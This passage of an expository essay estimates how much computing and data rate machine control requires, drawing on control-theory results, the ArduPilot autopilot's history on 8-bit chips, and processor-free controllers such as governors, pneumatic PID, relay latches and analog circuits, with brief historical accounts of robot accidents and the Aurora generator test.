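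In *Theory and implementation of event-triggered stabilization over digital channels*, Khojasteh, Hedayatpour and Franceschetti (2019) tested the theorem on a real pendulum, a plywood sheet 18 centimetres tall with two small propellers to push it upright. Its growth rate was 7.32 per second, so the theorem's minimum was 10.56 bits a second. The sensor sent a message only when the controller's estimate drifted too far from the measured state. When messages took at most 6 milliseconds to arrive, each contained one bit, and 8.66 bits a second kept the pendulum upright.

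That is below the minimum, but it doesn't contradict the theorem. The controller also inferred the size of the error from when each message arrived, and the 8.66 bits don't include that information. With delays of up to 15 milliseconds, the timing revealed less, so each message had to contain 7 bits. The experiment shows that the loop needed little information, but it doesn't show how little computing would be enough, because the controller was a Raspberry Pi 3, a small general-purpose computer far more powerful than an 8-bit chip.

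Ordinary controllers receive far more data than the minimum. A sensor that sends a 10-bit reading 1,000 times a second produces 10,000 bits a second, about 2,200 times what the 1-metre pendulum requires. Someone trying to disable such a loop by slowing its data link would have to slow it by about that factor before the theorem guaranteed that the pole would fall.

### What the theorem leaves out

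The minimum data rate only keeps the error from growing without limit, and making the error shrink quickly takes more bits a second. Khojasteh and colleagues show that making the error fall at a rate σ takes at least (A + σ) / ln 2 bits a second. If the 1-metre pendulum's lean has to shrink to about 37% of its size every second, σ is 1 and the minimum rises from 4.5 to about 6 bits a second. The survey *Feedback control under data rate constraints* (Nair, Zampieri and colleagues, 2007) reviews similar trade-offs between the data rate and other goals, such as how close the system stays to its target.

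Noise also limits accuracy. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) analyses a controller that receives one bit per sample. If disturbances never exceed a size B, and a is less than 2, the bit only has to indicate which side of the target x is on. The error eventually stays within B / (1 − a/2). With disturbances of up to 1 millimetre, this limit is 4 millimetres if a is 1.5 and 20 millimetres if a is 1.9. The system is stable in both cases, but an error of 20 millimetres may be too large for the job.

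If disturbances can be arbitrarily large, one will eventually push x far outside the expected range. Kostina and colleagues proved that one bit per sample is still enough to keep the system stable. Every few steps, the sensor uses its bit to report whether x is still within the expected range. If it isn't, the controller tries larger and larger ranges until one contains x.

Unreliable links raise the requirement further. Minero and colleagues studied wireless links whose capacity varies at random, and found a critical loss rate above which no amount of data per message can stabilise the system. Each lost message lets the squared error grow by a factor of a², so if losses are independent, the fraction lost must stay below 1/a² to keep the average squared error finite. The 1-metre pendulum can lose about half its messages when ten are sent each second, but only about one in 500 when one is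 sent each second.

The theorem also counts only the bits that reach the controller, not the operations the sensor and controller need to encode and interpret them. Khojasteh and colleagues assume that the sensor measures the full state of the system perfectly and that the controller applies its command with infinite precision. A requirement of 4.5 bits a second is therefore not enough to establish that a small chip can balance a pole. That requires counting operations, as with the robot arm, and some kinds of control need many more operations than PID does.

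### Where the cost grows

Some quantities are hard to measure directly. A gyroscope measures how fast a pendulum is turning, but an angle calculated by adding up its readings slowly drifts. An accelerometer directly indicates which way is down, but vibration disturbs it. The plywood pendulum had both sensors, and Khojasteh and colleagues combined their readings with a complementary filter, which uses the gyroscope for quick changes and the accelerometer for slow ones. A simple filter of this kind takes about three multiplications per reading, as many as the PID formula.

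A Kalman filter is a more powerful estimator, but it needs much more computation. Along with its estimates, it keeps a table of how uncertain they are and how their errors are related. For a small drone with four propellers, the estimates could be position, velocity, orientation and rate of turn, each in three directions. That makes 12 numbers, so the table has 12 rows and 12 columns. To predict the next table, the filter multiplies the current one by two others of the same size, which takes 2 × 12³, or 3,456, multiplications if it uses no shortcuts. At 1,000 updates a second, that is about 3.5 million multiplications a second.

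An 8-bit chip at 16 megahertz can do about 4 million multiplications a second, but only on 8-bit numbers, which are too coarse for this job. It couldn't run this filter at full speed, although 8-bit chips have flown small aircraft with simpler methods. If the drone's behaviour and its sensors' noise don't change, the table settles to fixed values, which an engineer can calculate in advance on a larger computer. The chip then needs only 144 multiplications for each prediction and 12 more for each sensor reading.

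The amount of arithmetic also rises when one motor's movement affects the others. In a robot arm, swinging the shoulder jerks the elbow. With six separate PID loops, the arm needs 18 multiplications per cycle. If every motor's command depends on the errors at all six joints, the arm needs 6 × 18, or 108. This count grows with the square of the number of joints, but it stays small for most machines.

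Model predictive control needs the most computation of the methods here, because it solves an optimisation problem at every step. The controller uses a model of the machine to predict what would happen over, say, the next ten steps under different commands. It searches for the sequence of commands that best follows the target without breaking any limits, such as a motor's maximum power or the distance to a wall. It applies the first command, discards the rest, and starts again with new measurements. PID control doesn't predict ahead, so it can't slow down early for an obstacle unless something else changes its target.

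In *TinyMPC*, Alavilli, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) got this method to run on the microcontrollers common in small robots. Their program was nearly ten times as fast as OSQP, a leading general-purpose solver. It also controlled a 27-gram drone as it followed fast paths and dodged moving obstacles.

Much of the reduction in computing comes from doing work in advance. *Code Generation and Conic Constraints for Model-Predictive Control on Microcontrollers with Conic-TinyMPC* (2024), which extends the method to more complicated limits, describes what this requires. The model of the machine must be linear, and neither the model nor the weights that define a good result may change. The program also uses one set of gains for every step of the prediction, calculated as if the prediction went on forever. The heaviest calculations then come out the same every time, so an engineer can do them beforehand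 and store the results. The chip solves the problem without the limits, adjusts the answer to respect them, and repeats both steps until the two answers agree.

Suppose a controller uses 12 numbers to describe a drone, commands four motors and predicts ten steps ahead. Running the model forward takes 10 × (144 + 48), or 1,920, multiplications. Each round also includes a backward pass of about the same size, so ten rounds take roughly 40,000 multiplications.

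| Calculation | Multiplications per cycle |
|---|---|
| PID control of one joint | 3 |
| PID control of six separate joints | 18 |
| The same for six joints that affect each other | 108 |
| Estimating 12 quantities from six readings, with stored gains | 216 |
| Updating the uncertainty table of a 12-quantity Kalman filter | 3,456 |
| Predictive control, ten steps ahead | about 40,000 |

At 100 decisions a second, predictive control would need about 4 million multiplications a second. That is too many for the 8-bit chip, which would have to multiply larger numbers, but a 32-bit microcontroller running at a few hundred megahertz could manage it. Even at 1,000 decisions a second, the 40 million multiplications a second would be less than a ten-millionth of an H100's peak rate.

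Many machines don't meet the conditions that make these savings possible. A drone that flips over, or an arm that reaches far out, responds differently from one moment to the next, so a fixed linear model is accurate only near one position. Nonlinear predictive control uses a more realistic model, but the controller then has to redo many of the calculations that TinyMPC stores. Earlier software could run this kind of control on a Raspberry Pi. *NMPCM* (2025) presents a way to run it on microcontrollers, by generating the program code in advance and giving the solver a good first guess so that it finds an answer faster. Another option is to train a neural policy on large computers beforehand, so the machine doesn't have to solve the problem at every step.

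## The computers inside working machines

Many people already run real machines on very small chips, as we would expect if these counts are about right. A weak chip can command a powerful machine because the power stage supplies the energy.

### From a pin to a megawatt

Many hobbyists have flown drones with the ATmega2560, an 8-bit microcontroller. According to Atmel's data sheet, it draws 500 microamps from a 1.8-volt supply at 1 megahertz, or 0.9 milliwatts. At its full speed of 16 megahertz, it needs at least 4.5 volts and draws more power, but still far too little to turn a pump.

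Suppose one of its pins has to start a 60-kilowatt pump. With typical parts, the command passes through four stages:

1. The pin supplies 10 milliamps at 5 volts, or 0.05 watts, to a small transistor.
2. The transistor connects a 24-volt supply to the coil of a relay, a switch that an electromagnet closes. The coil takes about 1 watt.
3. The relay connects mains power to the coil of a contactor, a much larger relay for motors. This coil takes about 10 watts.
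4. The contactor connects the pump to a three-phase supply. At 400 volts and 100 amps, its contacts can carry about 69 kilowatts.

The pump receives 1.2 million times as much power as the pin puts out. At each stage, a small amount of energy operates a switch that lets through a larger amount from a separate supply. The chip affects only the timing of the flow.

A single bit can be enough to command a large circuit breaker to close. In many of these breakers, a motor winds a spring in advance. On command, a small coil releases the latch holding the spring, which then pushes the contacts together. A three-phase breaker carrying 1,000 amps at 11,000 volts passes about 19 megawatts.

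Some machines need partial power. A transistor that is only partly on wastes energy as heat, so the controller usually switches it fully on and off thousands of times a second. If it is on 40% of the time, the motor gets about 40% of full power. A timer inside the chip produces these pulses from one stored number. An 8-bit number ranges from 0 to 255, so 102 gives 40%. The number is the same whether the power stage feeds a 5-watt fan or a 50-kilowatt motor.

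A machine's energy depends on its power stage and supply, not on the amount of computing. Large machines often need fewer corrections per second because heavy parts respond slowly. Big motor drives contain extra electronics to protect their transistors, but these protective electronics don't grow in proportion to the power. Higher power does require bigger transistors, cables and cooling, so the power stage of a large machine can be much harder to obtain than the chip.

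### From spacecraft to milling machines

Factories and pumping stations mostly use programmable logic controllers (PLCs), rugged computers that manufacturers introduced around 1970 to replace panels of relays. A PLC reads all its inputs, runs its program from top to bottom, sets all its outputs and starts again. One pass commonly takes a few milliseconds to a few tens of milliseconds. The outputs typically supply 24 volts at up to half an amp, enough to power the coil of a relay or a small contactor.

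The PUMA 560, an industrial robot arm from around 1980, is a good check on the earlier estimate for an arm with six joints. Each joint had its own 8-bit processor, which ran at 1 megahertz and corrected the joint's position about 1,000 times a second. Together, the six processors ran 6 million cycles a second, while Atmel's PID routine would need 5.3 million to correct six joints at the same rate. The close match is partly luck, since the processors differ and analog circuits handled the PUMA's faster inner loops. A separate 16-bit computer worked out where the arm should go and sent each joint a new target about every 28 milliseconds.

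Grbl, free software for milling machines, runs on the ATmega328P, a smaller chip in the same family as the ATmega2560. It moves a cutting tool along three axes by sending pulses to stepper motors, each of which turns by a small fixed angle per pulse. It can send more than 30,000 pulses a second, which leaves the chip about 530 clock cycles for each. If 1,600 pulses turn a motor once, and each turn moves the tool 5 millimetres, the tool can travel at about 94 millimetres a second. The software also plans up to 18 motions in advance so that it can slow the tool before a corner.

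Grbl needs so little computing partly because it doesn't measure where the tool is. It relies on the motors to make every step, so it runs no control loop in the strict sense. It also gets the path to cut from a laptop, as a series of instructions, and somebody has usually designed the part on a larger computer.

The Apollo Guidance Computer also relied on mainframes on the ground, which did much of the heavy computing for tracking the spacecraft and planning its course. The astronauts could take over the steering. The guidance computer took about 23 microseconds to add two numbers, so it could do some 43,000 additions a second. In the lunar module, its autopilot worked out ten times a second which thrusters to fire.

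The table compares some of these controllers, using commonly published figures for the Apollo computer, the Pixhawk board and the smaller memories.

| Controller | Word length | Clock | Working memory | Updates a second | What it commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Guidance Computer | 15 bits, plus a check bit | 2 MHz | 4 KB | 10 | Lunar module's thrusters and engine |
| Zilog Z8FMC16100 | 8 bits | 20 MHz | 0.5 KB | 4,000 | 500-watt washing-machine motor |
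| ATmega328P with Grbl | 8 bits | 16 MHz | 2 KB | 30,000 pulses | Three-axis milling machine |
| ATmega2560 with ArduPilot | 8 bits | 16 MHz | 8 KB | 100 | Drone with several propellers |
| Pixhawk with ArduPilot | 32 bits | 168 MHz | 256 KB | 400 | Drone with several propellers |

One update may be a single pulse to a motor or a full round of estimating a drone's position and correcting its flight, so the update rates don't show which tasks are harder. The memory figures are easier to compare. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, about ten million times as much as the ATmega2560.

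### An autopilot with 8 kilobytes

Volunteers and the company 3D Robotics developed ArduPilot, free autopilot software for model aircraft and ground vehicles. The original 2009 board could only navigate, so all but the most stable planes needed a separate unit to keep them level, as Make's *ArduPilot* explained. According to the project's own timeline, a plane flew an autonomous mission with motion sensors in December 2009, and a copter flew a fully autonomous one in April 2011. Later that year, 3D Robotics offered the APM 2.0 board, built around the ATmega2560, for $199 (Make, 2011).

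Tridgell, in *APM on Linux*, lists how promptly an autopilot has to handle each of its jobs. He was the programmer who maintained the 8-bit version, and wrote these slides about moving the software to larger computers. At 16 megahertz, his time limits correspond to these numbers of clock cycles:

| Job | Time scale | Clock cycles at 16 MHz |
|---|---|---|
| Signals on the wires to the sensors | 100 nanoseconds | 1.6 |
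| Edges of the pulses that set motor speed | 1 microsecond | 16 |
| Gyroscopes and accelerometers | 1 millisecond | 16,000 |
| Barometer, compass and airspeed | 20 milliseconds | 320,000 |
| GPS | 200 milliseconds | 3.2 million |

An ordinary program would be too slow for the signals on the sensor wires and would have difficulty with the motor pulses. The ATmega2560 has separate circuits for both, including timers that produce pulses while the processor does other work. For the remaining jobs, the processor has thousands or millions of cycles between readings.

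The copter software ran its main loop 100 times a second, so each pass could take up to 160,000 cycles. It tracked the aircraft's orientation with a direction cosine matrix (DCM), a table of nine numbers that records which way the aircraft's three axes point. On each pass, the software rotated the table slightly to match the gyroscope readings and used the other sensors to slowly correct its drift. Multiplying two of these tables takes 27 multiplications. In the forum discussion *Main loop speed*, a user asked why rival copters ran their loops 500 times a second. A developer replied that the others mostly used Kalman filters and similar methods, that DCM was much more efficient, and that tests at 100 loops a second had given really good results.

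Even so, this estimate took up much of the chip's time. The motion sensor on the APM 2.0 could combine its own readings, and Make reported that using this feature would free nearly 40% of the ATmega2560's processing power. The GPS receiver and the units that drove the motors also had their own small processors. The whole drone therefore had more computing power than its main chip alone, though still very little by the standards of AI.

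In October 2012 Tridgell's team won the Outback Challenge, an Australian search-and-rescue contest for unmanned aircraft, with a plane that carried an APM2 and a Pandaboard, a small Linux computer. The APM2's 8-bit chip kept the plane on course, while the Pandaboard searched pictures of the ground for a missing person. Tridgell's slides say that complex drones often carry a Linux computer for imaging.

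### Whether 8 bits had been enough

The chip's memory filled up. In *When to declare APM 2.x codebases "feature complete" and move on?*, Anderson (2013) proposed that developers stop adding features to the 8-bit version and move to Pixhawk, a new 32-bit board. Anderson ran 3D Robotics, which sold both boards. Randy Mackay, who led the copter software, agreed because adding anything to the 8-bit version had become "pretty much impossible". Another developer suspected that his eight-propeller copter was already overloading the chip, because the copter stopped sending data to the ground whenever he told it to hover.

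Tridgell disagreed about planes and ground vehicles, whose software still had some room. He argued that if the two versions diverged, he would have to test each of them in flight, which would be more work. He kept the 8-bit version going until September 2015. By then the plane software was within about 100 bytes of filling the chip's 256 kilobytes of program memory, and he was reading through compiled code to find bytes to save. The last major release for the 8-bit boards lacked terrain following, camera control and advanced responses to failures, according to ArduPilot's *APM:Plane 3.4.0 released*. It also lacked the new extended Kalman filter, a version of the Kalman filter for nonlinear systems.

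That filter would have been hard to run on the ATmega2560 even with more program memory. ArduPilot's first version tracked 22 quantities, so its table of uncertainties had 484 entries (22 × 22). At four bytes each, the table alone would fill nearly a quarter of the chip's working memory. Without shortcuts, one prediction would take 21,296 multiplications (2 × 22³), compared with 27 for rotating a DCM table.

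Some users thought the project should have stayed with the old chip. In *My Opinion of the ArduPilot Platform and APM 2.x HW*, Olson (2016) argued that most hobbyists needed only 8 bits and that 3D Robotics had pushed the project towards a more expensive product. By his account, a copter he had built around a cheap copy of the old board flew 7.62 miles on its own through 59 waypoints and other commands, stayed within 6 or 7 feet of its planned track, and landed within 14 inches of its takeoff point.

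One developer replied that the 8-bit chip couldn't run the Kalman filter, damp the effects of acceleration, or handle smooth curved paths between waypoints, and that a helicopter needed all three to fly really well. Olson accepted the point about the filter but said that about half of his waypoints had used curved paths without a single problem. Another participant had raced model cars with both boards and found Pixhawk much faster and more accurate. But his Pixhawk car also had a second GPS receiver, so the chip may not explain the whole difference.

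Tridgell rejected the charge about 3D Robotics. He wrote that the company had wanted to drop the old boards soon after Pixhawk came out, but the developers had refused. He stopped supporting them because finding room for even very simple features was taking nearly all his time, and nobody answered his call for a volunteer to take over.

The two sides disagreed largely because Olson wanted a chip that could fly his copter, while the developers wanted one they could keep adding features to. Nobody in the dispute denied that the 8-bit board could fly a copter through a long list of waypoints, which is what matters in judging how much computing a machine needs. Olson's figures are his own and come from one flight. The project's record of autonomous missions on 8-bit boards is better evidence, because it covers several years and different kinds of aircraft.

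### Why new machines have more computing than they need

The developers were also unsure how much the faster chip would improve flight. In *Running copter inner loop at 400Hz on Pixhawk/Iris?*, Anderson (2013) asked whether Pixhawk should run the copter's loop four times as fast. Robert Lefebvre, who wrote much of the helicopter code, doubted it would help, since propellers can't change speed 400 times a second, and he called the idea "purely marketing driven". Another developer had found good stability at less than 50 hertz. But an engineer who had flown a rival 32-bit board with a main loop of 200 to 250 hertz said the flight was noticeably smoother, though none of them offered measurements.

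The project adopted the faster loop, and the new chip still had time to spare. Early in 2015, the copter software finished its work in about 0.5 milliseconds of each 2.5-millisecond cycle and used about 17% of Pixhawk's processing time (Tridgell, 2015, *scheduler boosting in master for ArduPilot*).

Much of the extra capacity in modern machines goes to jobs other than regulation, such as running screens and keeping diagnostic records. A small colour screen of 320 by 240 pixels, at two bytes a pixel, needs 153,600 bytes to hold one picture, nearly 19 times the ATmega2560's working memory. ArduPilot's 2015 release let Pixhawk users save every reading from the gyroscopes and accelerometers to trace vibrations. Six two-byte readings every millisecond would fill the ATmega2560's working memory in about 0.7 seconds.

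Tridgell's slides list WiFi and cameras as reasons to run a drone's autopilot under Linux, along with avoiding the size and wiring of a separate computer. But Linux made the timing worse. The autopilot often missed its deadlines under the standard version, so he had to switch to a real-time one. He planned to use two small, much simpler extra processors on the same board for the motor pulses.

A bigger chip also saves programmers' time. One participant in the dispute over the 8-bit boards joked that a suitable 32-bit chip could run Python, which is easy to write but slow to execute, and still perform about as well as the ATmega2560 running C. Another participant put the price of a 32-bit board with GPS at $107 and an 8-bit one at $79. At those prices, a company that sells 1,000 machines would pay $28,000 more for 32-bit boards, but it could easily spend more than that on a programmer who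 had to save memory byte by byte.

Of the reasons for using more computing, better estimation is the most closely related to control. ArduPilot's developers said the extended Kalman filter significantly improved flight performance, and they made it the default on boards that could run it. But the chip in a new machine shows only that this much computing is enough to run it. Many designers buy more than they need because it is cheap.

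### Harm without an intelligent controller

Controlling a machine well is harder than making it dangerous. Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, is the first person known to have been killed by a robot. On 25 January 1979, a robot that fetched parts from storage was running slowly, so he climbed into the storage rack to get parts himself (Guinness World Records' *First human killed by a robot*). The arm of the one-ton robot struck him in the head and killed him instantly.

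Williams's family sued the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, and a jury awarded them $10 million. The family claimed that the robot had no safety mechanisms and didn't even make a noise to warn workers that it was near, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*. To kill Williams, the robot only had to continue a movement that was part of its normal work; it didn't need to recognise him. Whatever computer sets it moving, a one-tonne mass at walking pace, 1.4 metres a second, has about as much energy as a 50-kilogram load dropped from 2 metres.

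People sometimes credit such machines with more intelligence than the evidence supports. *On Robots Killing People*, a 2023 essay by Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer published on Schneier on Security, describes the death of Kenji Urada at a Kawasaki factory in 1981. It quotes a legal scholar who wrote that the robot had determined that pushing Urada into another machine was the most efficient way to eliminate a threat. Readers objected in the comments, and one cited a press report in which factory officials explained the death without any reasoning by the robot. They said that unhooking the fence around the robot would have cut its power, but Urada had apparently jumped over the fence and then accidentally brushed against the on-switch.

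Schneier and Ottenheimer also report 41 recorded deaths from workplace robots in the United States between 1992 and 2017, which they think is probably an undercount. These deaths were accidents, so they don't show that a simple controller could find and harm a particular person. That would usually require recognising and following the person, which can take much more computing.

Deliberately damaging a fixed machine doesn't require such recognition. In the Aurora test of 2007, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a 27-ton diesel generator by sending harmful commands to a circuit breaker. The commands contained hardly any energy, and the forces that broke the generator came from its own motion and from the grid. The test took little computing, but the engineers had access to the breaker's controls and understood how generators behave. Someone without that understanding might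 get some of it from a capable AI model, but a very small computer could still send the commands.

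## Control without a processor

Dangerous equipment can be controlled without a computer. Engineers used weights, compressed air, relays and amplifiers to regulate engines, refineries and aircraft long before they had processors small enough to build into them. A rule that works through processors can't cover a controller without one, but how much that matters depends on which tasks people could still do with such controllers.

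### Weights and cams

The centrifugal governor is one of the oldest controllers for powerful machines. Christiaan Huygens invented it in the 17th century for windmills and water wheels, and James Watt adapted it to his steam engine in 1788. The engine turns an upright spindle with two heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the balls sink and the valve opens again.

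The balls settle where gravity balances their tendency to fly outwards. If the arms hang from the spindle itself, the balls then lie a height h below the pivot:

h = g / ω²

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity and ω is the speed in radians per second. At 60 turns a minute, h is about 24.8 centimetres. A 10% rise in speed, to 66 turns, reduces h to 20.5 centimetres and lifts the balls by about 4 centimetres, more than enough to move a valve. At 600 turns a minute, h is only 2.5 millimetres, and the same 10% rise lifts the balls by less than half a millimetre, so faster engines needed governors with springs or extra weights.

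A governor has the same weakness as the proportional rule that left the robot arm short of its target. A heavier load needs a wider valve opening, but the linkage holds the valve wider open only while the balls are lower, so the engine ends up running a little slower than before.

Machines can also run a sequence mechanically, with cams. A cam is a disc with an uneven edge that pushes a lever as it turns. In older washing machines, a small motor slowly turned a set of cams, which switched the water valve, the heater and the drum motor on and off in order. Cams already guided the cutting tools of automatic lathes in the 19th century. The shape of the cam determines the sequence, so changing the sequence requires a new cam.

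Punched cards were easier to replace. A NASA history of flight control (2023) reports that in the late 1940s a program on punched cards entirely controlled a C-54 transport aircraft's flight from Newfoundland to England, while the pilots only kept watch. The people who prepared the cards had already decided the route, much as somebody designs a part before Grbl cuts it.

### PID control with compressed air

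For much of the 20th century, refineries and chemical plants ran PID control on compressed air. Their controllers relied on a nozzle and a flapper, a flat plate that sits a fraction of a millimetre in front of the nozzle. Air enters a small chamber through a narrow restriction and escapes through the nozzle. When the flapper moves closer, less air escapes and the pressure in the chamber rises. A tiny movement causes a large change in pressure, and that pressure operates a valve elsewhere in the plant.

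Bellows and levers do the arithmetic:

1. One bellows expands with the measured pressure and another with the set point. They push a lever in opposite directions, so the lever's movement represents the error, and it moves the flapper.
2. A feedback bellows, which the output pressure fills, pushes the flapper back. This makes the output proportional to the error, and the lengths of the levers set the gain.
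3. Another bellows works against the feedback bellows, but air reaches it slowly through a needle valve. While an error lasts, the pressure in this bellows keeps changing and the output keeps moving, which gives the integral term.
4. A second needle valve delays the air on its way to the feedback bellows. A sudden error then briefly gets a stronger response, which gives the derivative term.

Such controllers spread after 1930, when Clesson Mason of the Foxboro Company combined the nozzle and flapper with this kind of feedback. Plants settled on air-pressure signals between about 0.2 and 1 bar, starting above zero so that a broken pipe isn't mistaken for a low reading.

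The same air can also move the valve. A pressure of 1 bar on a diaphragm of 500 square centimetres exerts a force of 5,000 newtons, roughly the weight of half a tonne, so a large valve needs no electric motor. The controller also makes no sparks, which is valuable in a refinery.

Its main limit is speed. A change in pressure travels no faster than sound, so it takes at least 0.3 seconds to cover 100 metres of pipe, and longer in practice because air has to fill the pipe. This delay hardly affects a furnace that takes minutes to warm up, but it is far too long for the washing-machine motor, whose controller corrects the current every 250 microseconds. Sound travels less than 9 centimetres in that time. Pneumatic controllers also need clean, dry air because dirt can block the restriction. Mechanics have to readjust the controllers as springs and bellows age.

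### Relays that remember

Relays are better suited to switching things on and off in the right order. In a motor's start-stop circuit, for example, current flows from the supply to the relay's coil through the Stop button, which conducts unless pressed, and then the Start button, which conducts only while pressed. A second wire bypasses the Start button through one of the relay's own contacts.

1. The operator presses Start. Current reaches the coil, and the relay closes its contacts, including the one beside the Start button.
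2. The operator lets go. Current now flows around the button through the relay's own contact, so the relay stays on.
3. The operator presses Stop. The coil loses its current and the contacts open. When the operator releases Stop, no current returns, because both routes past the Start button are open.

Another contact on the same relay switches the motor. The circuit is a latch, which stores one bit recording whether the motor should be running. It loses that bit in a power cut, so the motor doesn't start unexpectedly when the power comes back.

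The motor runs if Stop is not pressed AND either Start is pressed OR the relay is already on. Two contacts one after the other give AND, because both must close before current can flow. Two contacts side by side give OR. A contact that opens when its coil is on gives NOT. With enough of these, one can build any digital computer. Konrad Zuse's Z3 of 1941 did floating-point arithmetic with about 2,600 relays.

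By commonly quoted figures, the Z3 took about 0.8 seconds to add two numbers and 3 seconds to multiply them, so it would need about 12 seconds for the three multiplications and four additions of PID control. That is fast enough for the furnace that needs a correction every 30 seconds, although somebody would have had to type in the temperature on the Z3's keyboard. The machine weighed about a tonne and drew 4 kilowatts.

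Factories used relays for logic and left the arithmetic to other devices. A panel that filled, heated and drained a tank could use one latch for each step. The heating latch would switch on only when both the filling latch was on and a float switch detected that the tank was full, and then release the filling latch. Each additional step takes at least one more relay, as do most exceptions, such as stopping halfway or skipping the heating.

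A large production line could need hundreds or thousands of relays, and wear was one of two problems that grew with their number. A relay that lasts a million operations and switches every 30 seconds, day and night, will wear out in about 11 months. Electricians maintaining a panel of 1,000 such relays would have to find and replace a failed one about every eight hours on average.

The other problem was that electricians had to alter the panels wire by wire when a car maker changed its models. Siemens had sold transistor-based controls under the name Simatic since 1958. These had no contacts to wear out, but engineers built each one for a particular machine, so they still needed rewiring.

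Programmable logic controllers stored their logic in memory, so engineers could change a sequence without moving wires between relays. Dick Morley and his colleagues at Bedford and Associates began work on the Modicon 084 for General Motors in 1968. Digital Equipment Corporation delivered a rival, the PDP-14, in June 1969, and it was first used to control a gear-grinding machine. Engineers could still write the logic for both controllers as a ladder diagram, the drawing that electricians already used for relay circuits. The PDP-14's program was read-only, however, so changing it meant changing the memory itself.

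Relays didn't disappear from these machines. PLCs still use them to switch larger currents, and designers still wire some interlocks directly through relays.

### Two resistors and a capacitor

An analog circuit can regulate much faster than relays or pneumatic controls. It represents each quantity as a voltage, and all its parts work at the same time. The usual building block is the operational amplifier, or op-amp, which has a very high gain. As the Computer History Museum explains, op-amps and a few other components can add and subtract voltages, multiply them by a constant, and integrate them over time.

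A proportional-integral (PI) controller, which is PID without the derivative term, needs only one op-amp. The error voltage e reaches the op-amp's inverting input through a resistor R1. A second resistor R2 and a capacitor C, in series, connect the output back to that input. The op-amp's other input stays at 0 volts.

Two properties of a good op-amp make the circuit easy to analyse. Almost no current flows into its inputs, and with this feedback it adjusts its output to keep the inverting input very close to 0 volts. The current through R1 is therefore e/R1, and all of it has to continue through R2 and C. It produces a voltage of (R2/R1) × e across the resistor. The capacitor stores the charge that the current delivers, so its voltage is the integral of e divided by R1 × C. The output is minus the sum of the two:

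u(t) = −[(R2/R1) × e(t) + (1/(R1 × C)) × ∫e(t)dt]

Apart from the minus sign, which another op-amp can reverse, this matches the first two terms of the PID formula. The gains are:

Kp = R2/R1 and Ki = 1/(R1 × C)

With an R1 of 100,000 ohms, an R2 of 500,000 ohms and a C of 10 microfarads, Kp is 5 and Ki is 1 per second. If the error jumps to 0.1 volts and stays there, the output immediately changes by 0.5 volts and then by another 0.1 volts every second. The circuit has no program and takes no samples, and a common op-amp responds within microseconds.

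An analog controller is less precise than a digital one. Ordinary resistors may be 5% off their stated value and capacitors 20%, so the integral gain could be up to 32% too high. Feedback makes the loop fairly tolerant of this error, and an engineer can correct the gain with an adjustable resistor.

Drift is harder to remove. A real op-amp behaves as if its input carried a small extra voltage. If that voltage is 2 millivolts and the temperature sensor gives 10 millivolts per degree, the furnace settles 0.2 degrees from its target. The extra voltage changes as the circuit warms up or ages, and the furnace's temperature changes with it.

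Slow processes cause a different problem. If the integral term should take ten minutes to match the proportional term, R2 × C has to be 600 seconds. With the same capacitor, R2 would have to be 60 million ohms. The current would then be so small that leakage through the capacitor or across a dusty circuit board could make the accumulated error inaccurate. A microcontroller can add up errors for days without losing any of the total.

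### Hoelzer's computer for the V-2

Analog circuits have nevertheless handled very demanding control tasks. Helmut Hoelzer, a German engineering student and glider pilot, wanted an instrument to calculate his true speed, without the effect of the wind. According to NASA, a teacher refused him money for the parts. During the Second World War, he joined Wernher von Braun's team at Peenemünde, which was developing the V-2, the first large ballistic missile.

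The rocket was hard to keep steady because the liquid propellants sloshed in their tanks and gusts of wind pushed it off course. A controller that responded only to the rocket's angle would have overshot the proper direction when correcting it, and each swing could have been larger than the last. Hoelzer's circuit therefore also responded to how fast the angle was changing, as the derivative term does in PID control. The firms working on the problem could have added instruments to measure this rate, but the circuit calculated it from the angle signals the rocket already had, at a small fraction of the cost.

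He called the device the *Mischgerät*, or "mixing computer", and NASA describes it as the first fully electronic active control system. It weighed about 15 kilograms. It succeeded partly because it had to work for only about a minute of powered flight, which gave drift little time to build up, and partly because large fins helped to steady the rocket.

Designing the controller took more computing than running it. Test flights were an expensive way to find mistakes, especially when the engine failed before the engineers had learned anything about the controls, so Hoelzer built an electronic simulator. In 1941 he and an assistant also completed a general-purpose analog computer. *Helmut Hoelzer's Fully Electronic Analog Computer* (Tomayko, 1985) traces it to ideas he had as a student in 1935. Somebody could have skipped most of this work by copying a finished controller, but not when designing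 one for a new machine.

Analog control later spread to aircraft. Avro Canada's CF-105 Arrow, which first flew in March 1958, used analog circuits to counter a tendency to swing from side to side, which would otherwise have required a much larger tail fin. Apollo commanders practised Moon landings in a training vehicle that had analog electronic controls and no mechanical backup. NASA considers it the first genuine fly-by-wire vehicle. In such vehicles, electrical signals replace the mechanical links between the pilot's controls and the actuators.

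The engineers at NASA's Flight Research Center who then turned to digital computers found software troublesome, but putting the control rules in code gave them more flexibility. In an analog autopilot, every gain is a physical part. One with four flight modes and 50 gains in each might need 200 resistors, plus switches to choose among them. A microcontroller could store the same 200 gains in 400 bytes.

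### A processor from separate transistors

Digital logic built from individual transistors is an option between an analog circuit and a microcontroller. George Devol and Joseph Engelberger introduced the industrial robot Unimate in 1961, before microprocessors existed. Its first prototypes used vacuum tubes as digital switches, and later versions used transistors.

*The MOnSter 6502*, by Schlaepfer and Evil Mad Scientist Laboratories, describes a more recent example. They rebuilt the 6502, the 8-bit processor of the Apple II and many other early home computers, on a 12-by-15-inch circuit board, about 7,000 times the area of the original chip. The working circuit has 3,218 transistors and 1,019 resistors. Lights that show what the processor is doing, and the parts that drive them, bring the total to 4,769 components.

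The replica runs BASIC programs, but it is reliable only up to about 50 kilohertz, a twentieth of the original's clock rate, because its separate transistors take much more charge to switch than the tiny ones on a chip. The board draws up to 10 watts, much of it for the lights, and its makers estimated that each board would cost between $2,000 and $4,000.

Such a processor could still regulate something slow. Atmel's PID routine takes 877 clock cycles on a newer 8-bit chip. The 6502 would need more, perhaps 5,000, because it has no multiplication instruction. At 50 kilohertz, it could make ten corrections a second, which is enough for a furnace or a water tank but far below the 1,000 a second used for a robot arm's joint.

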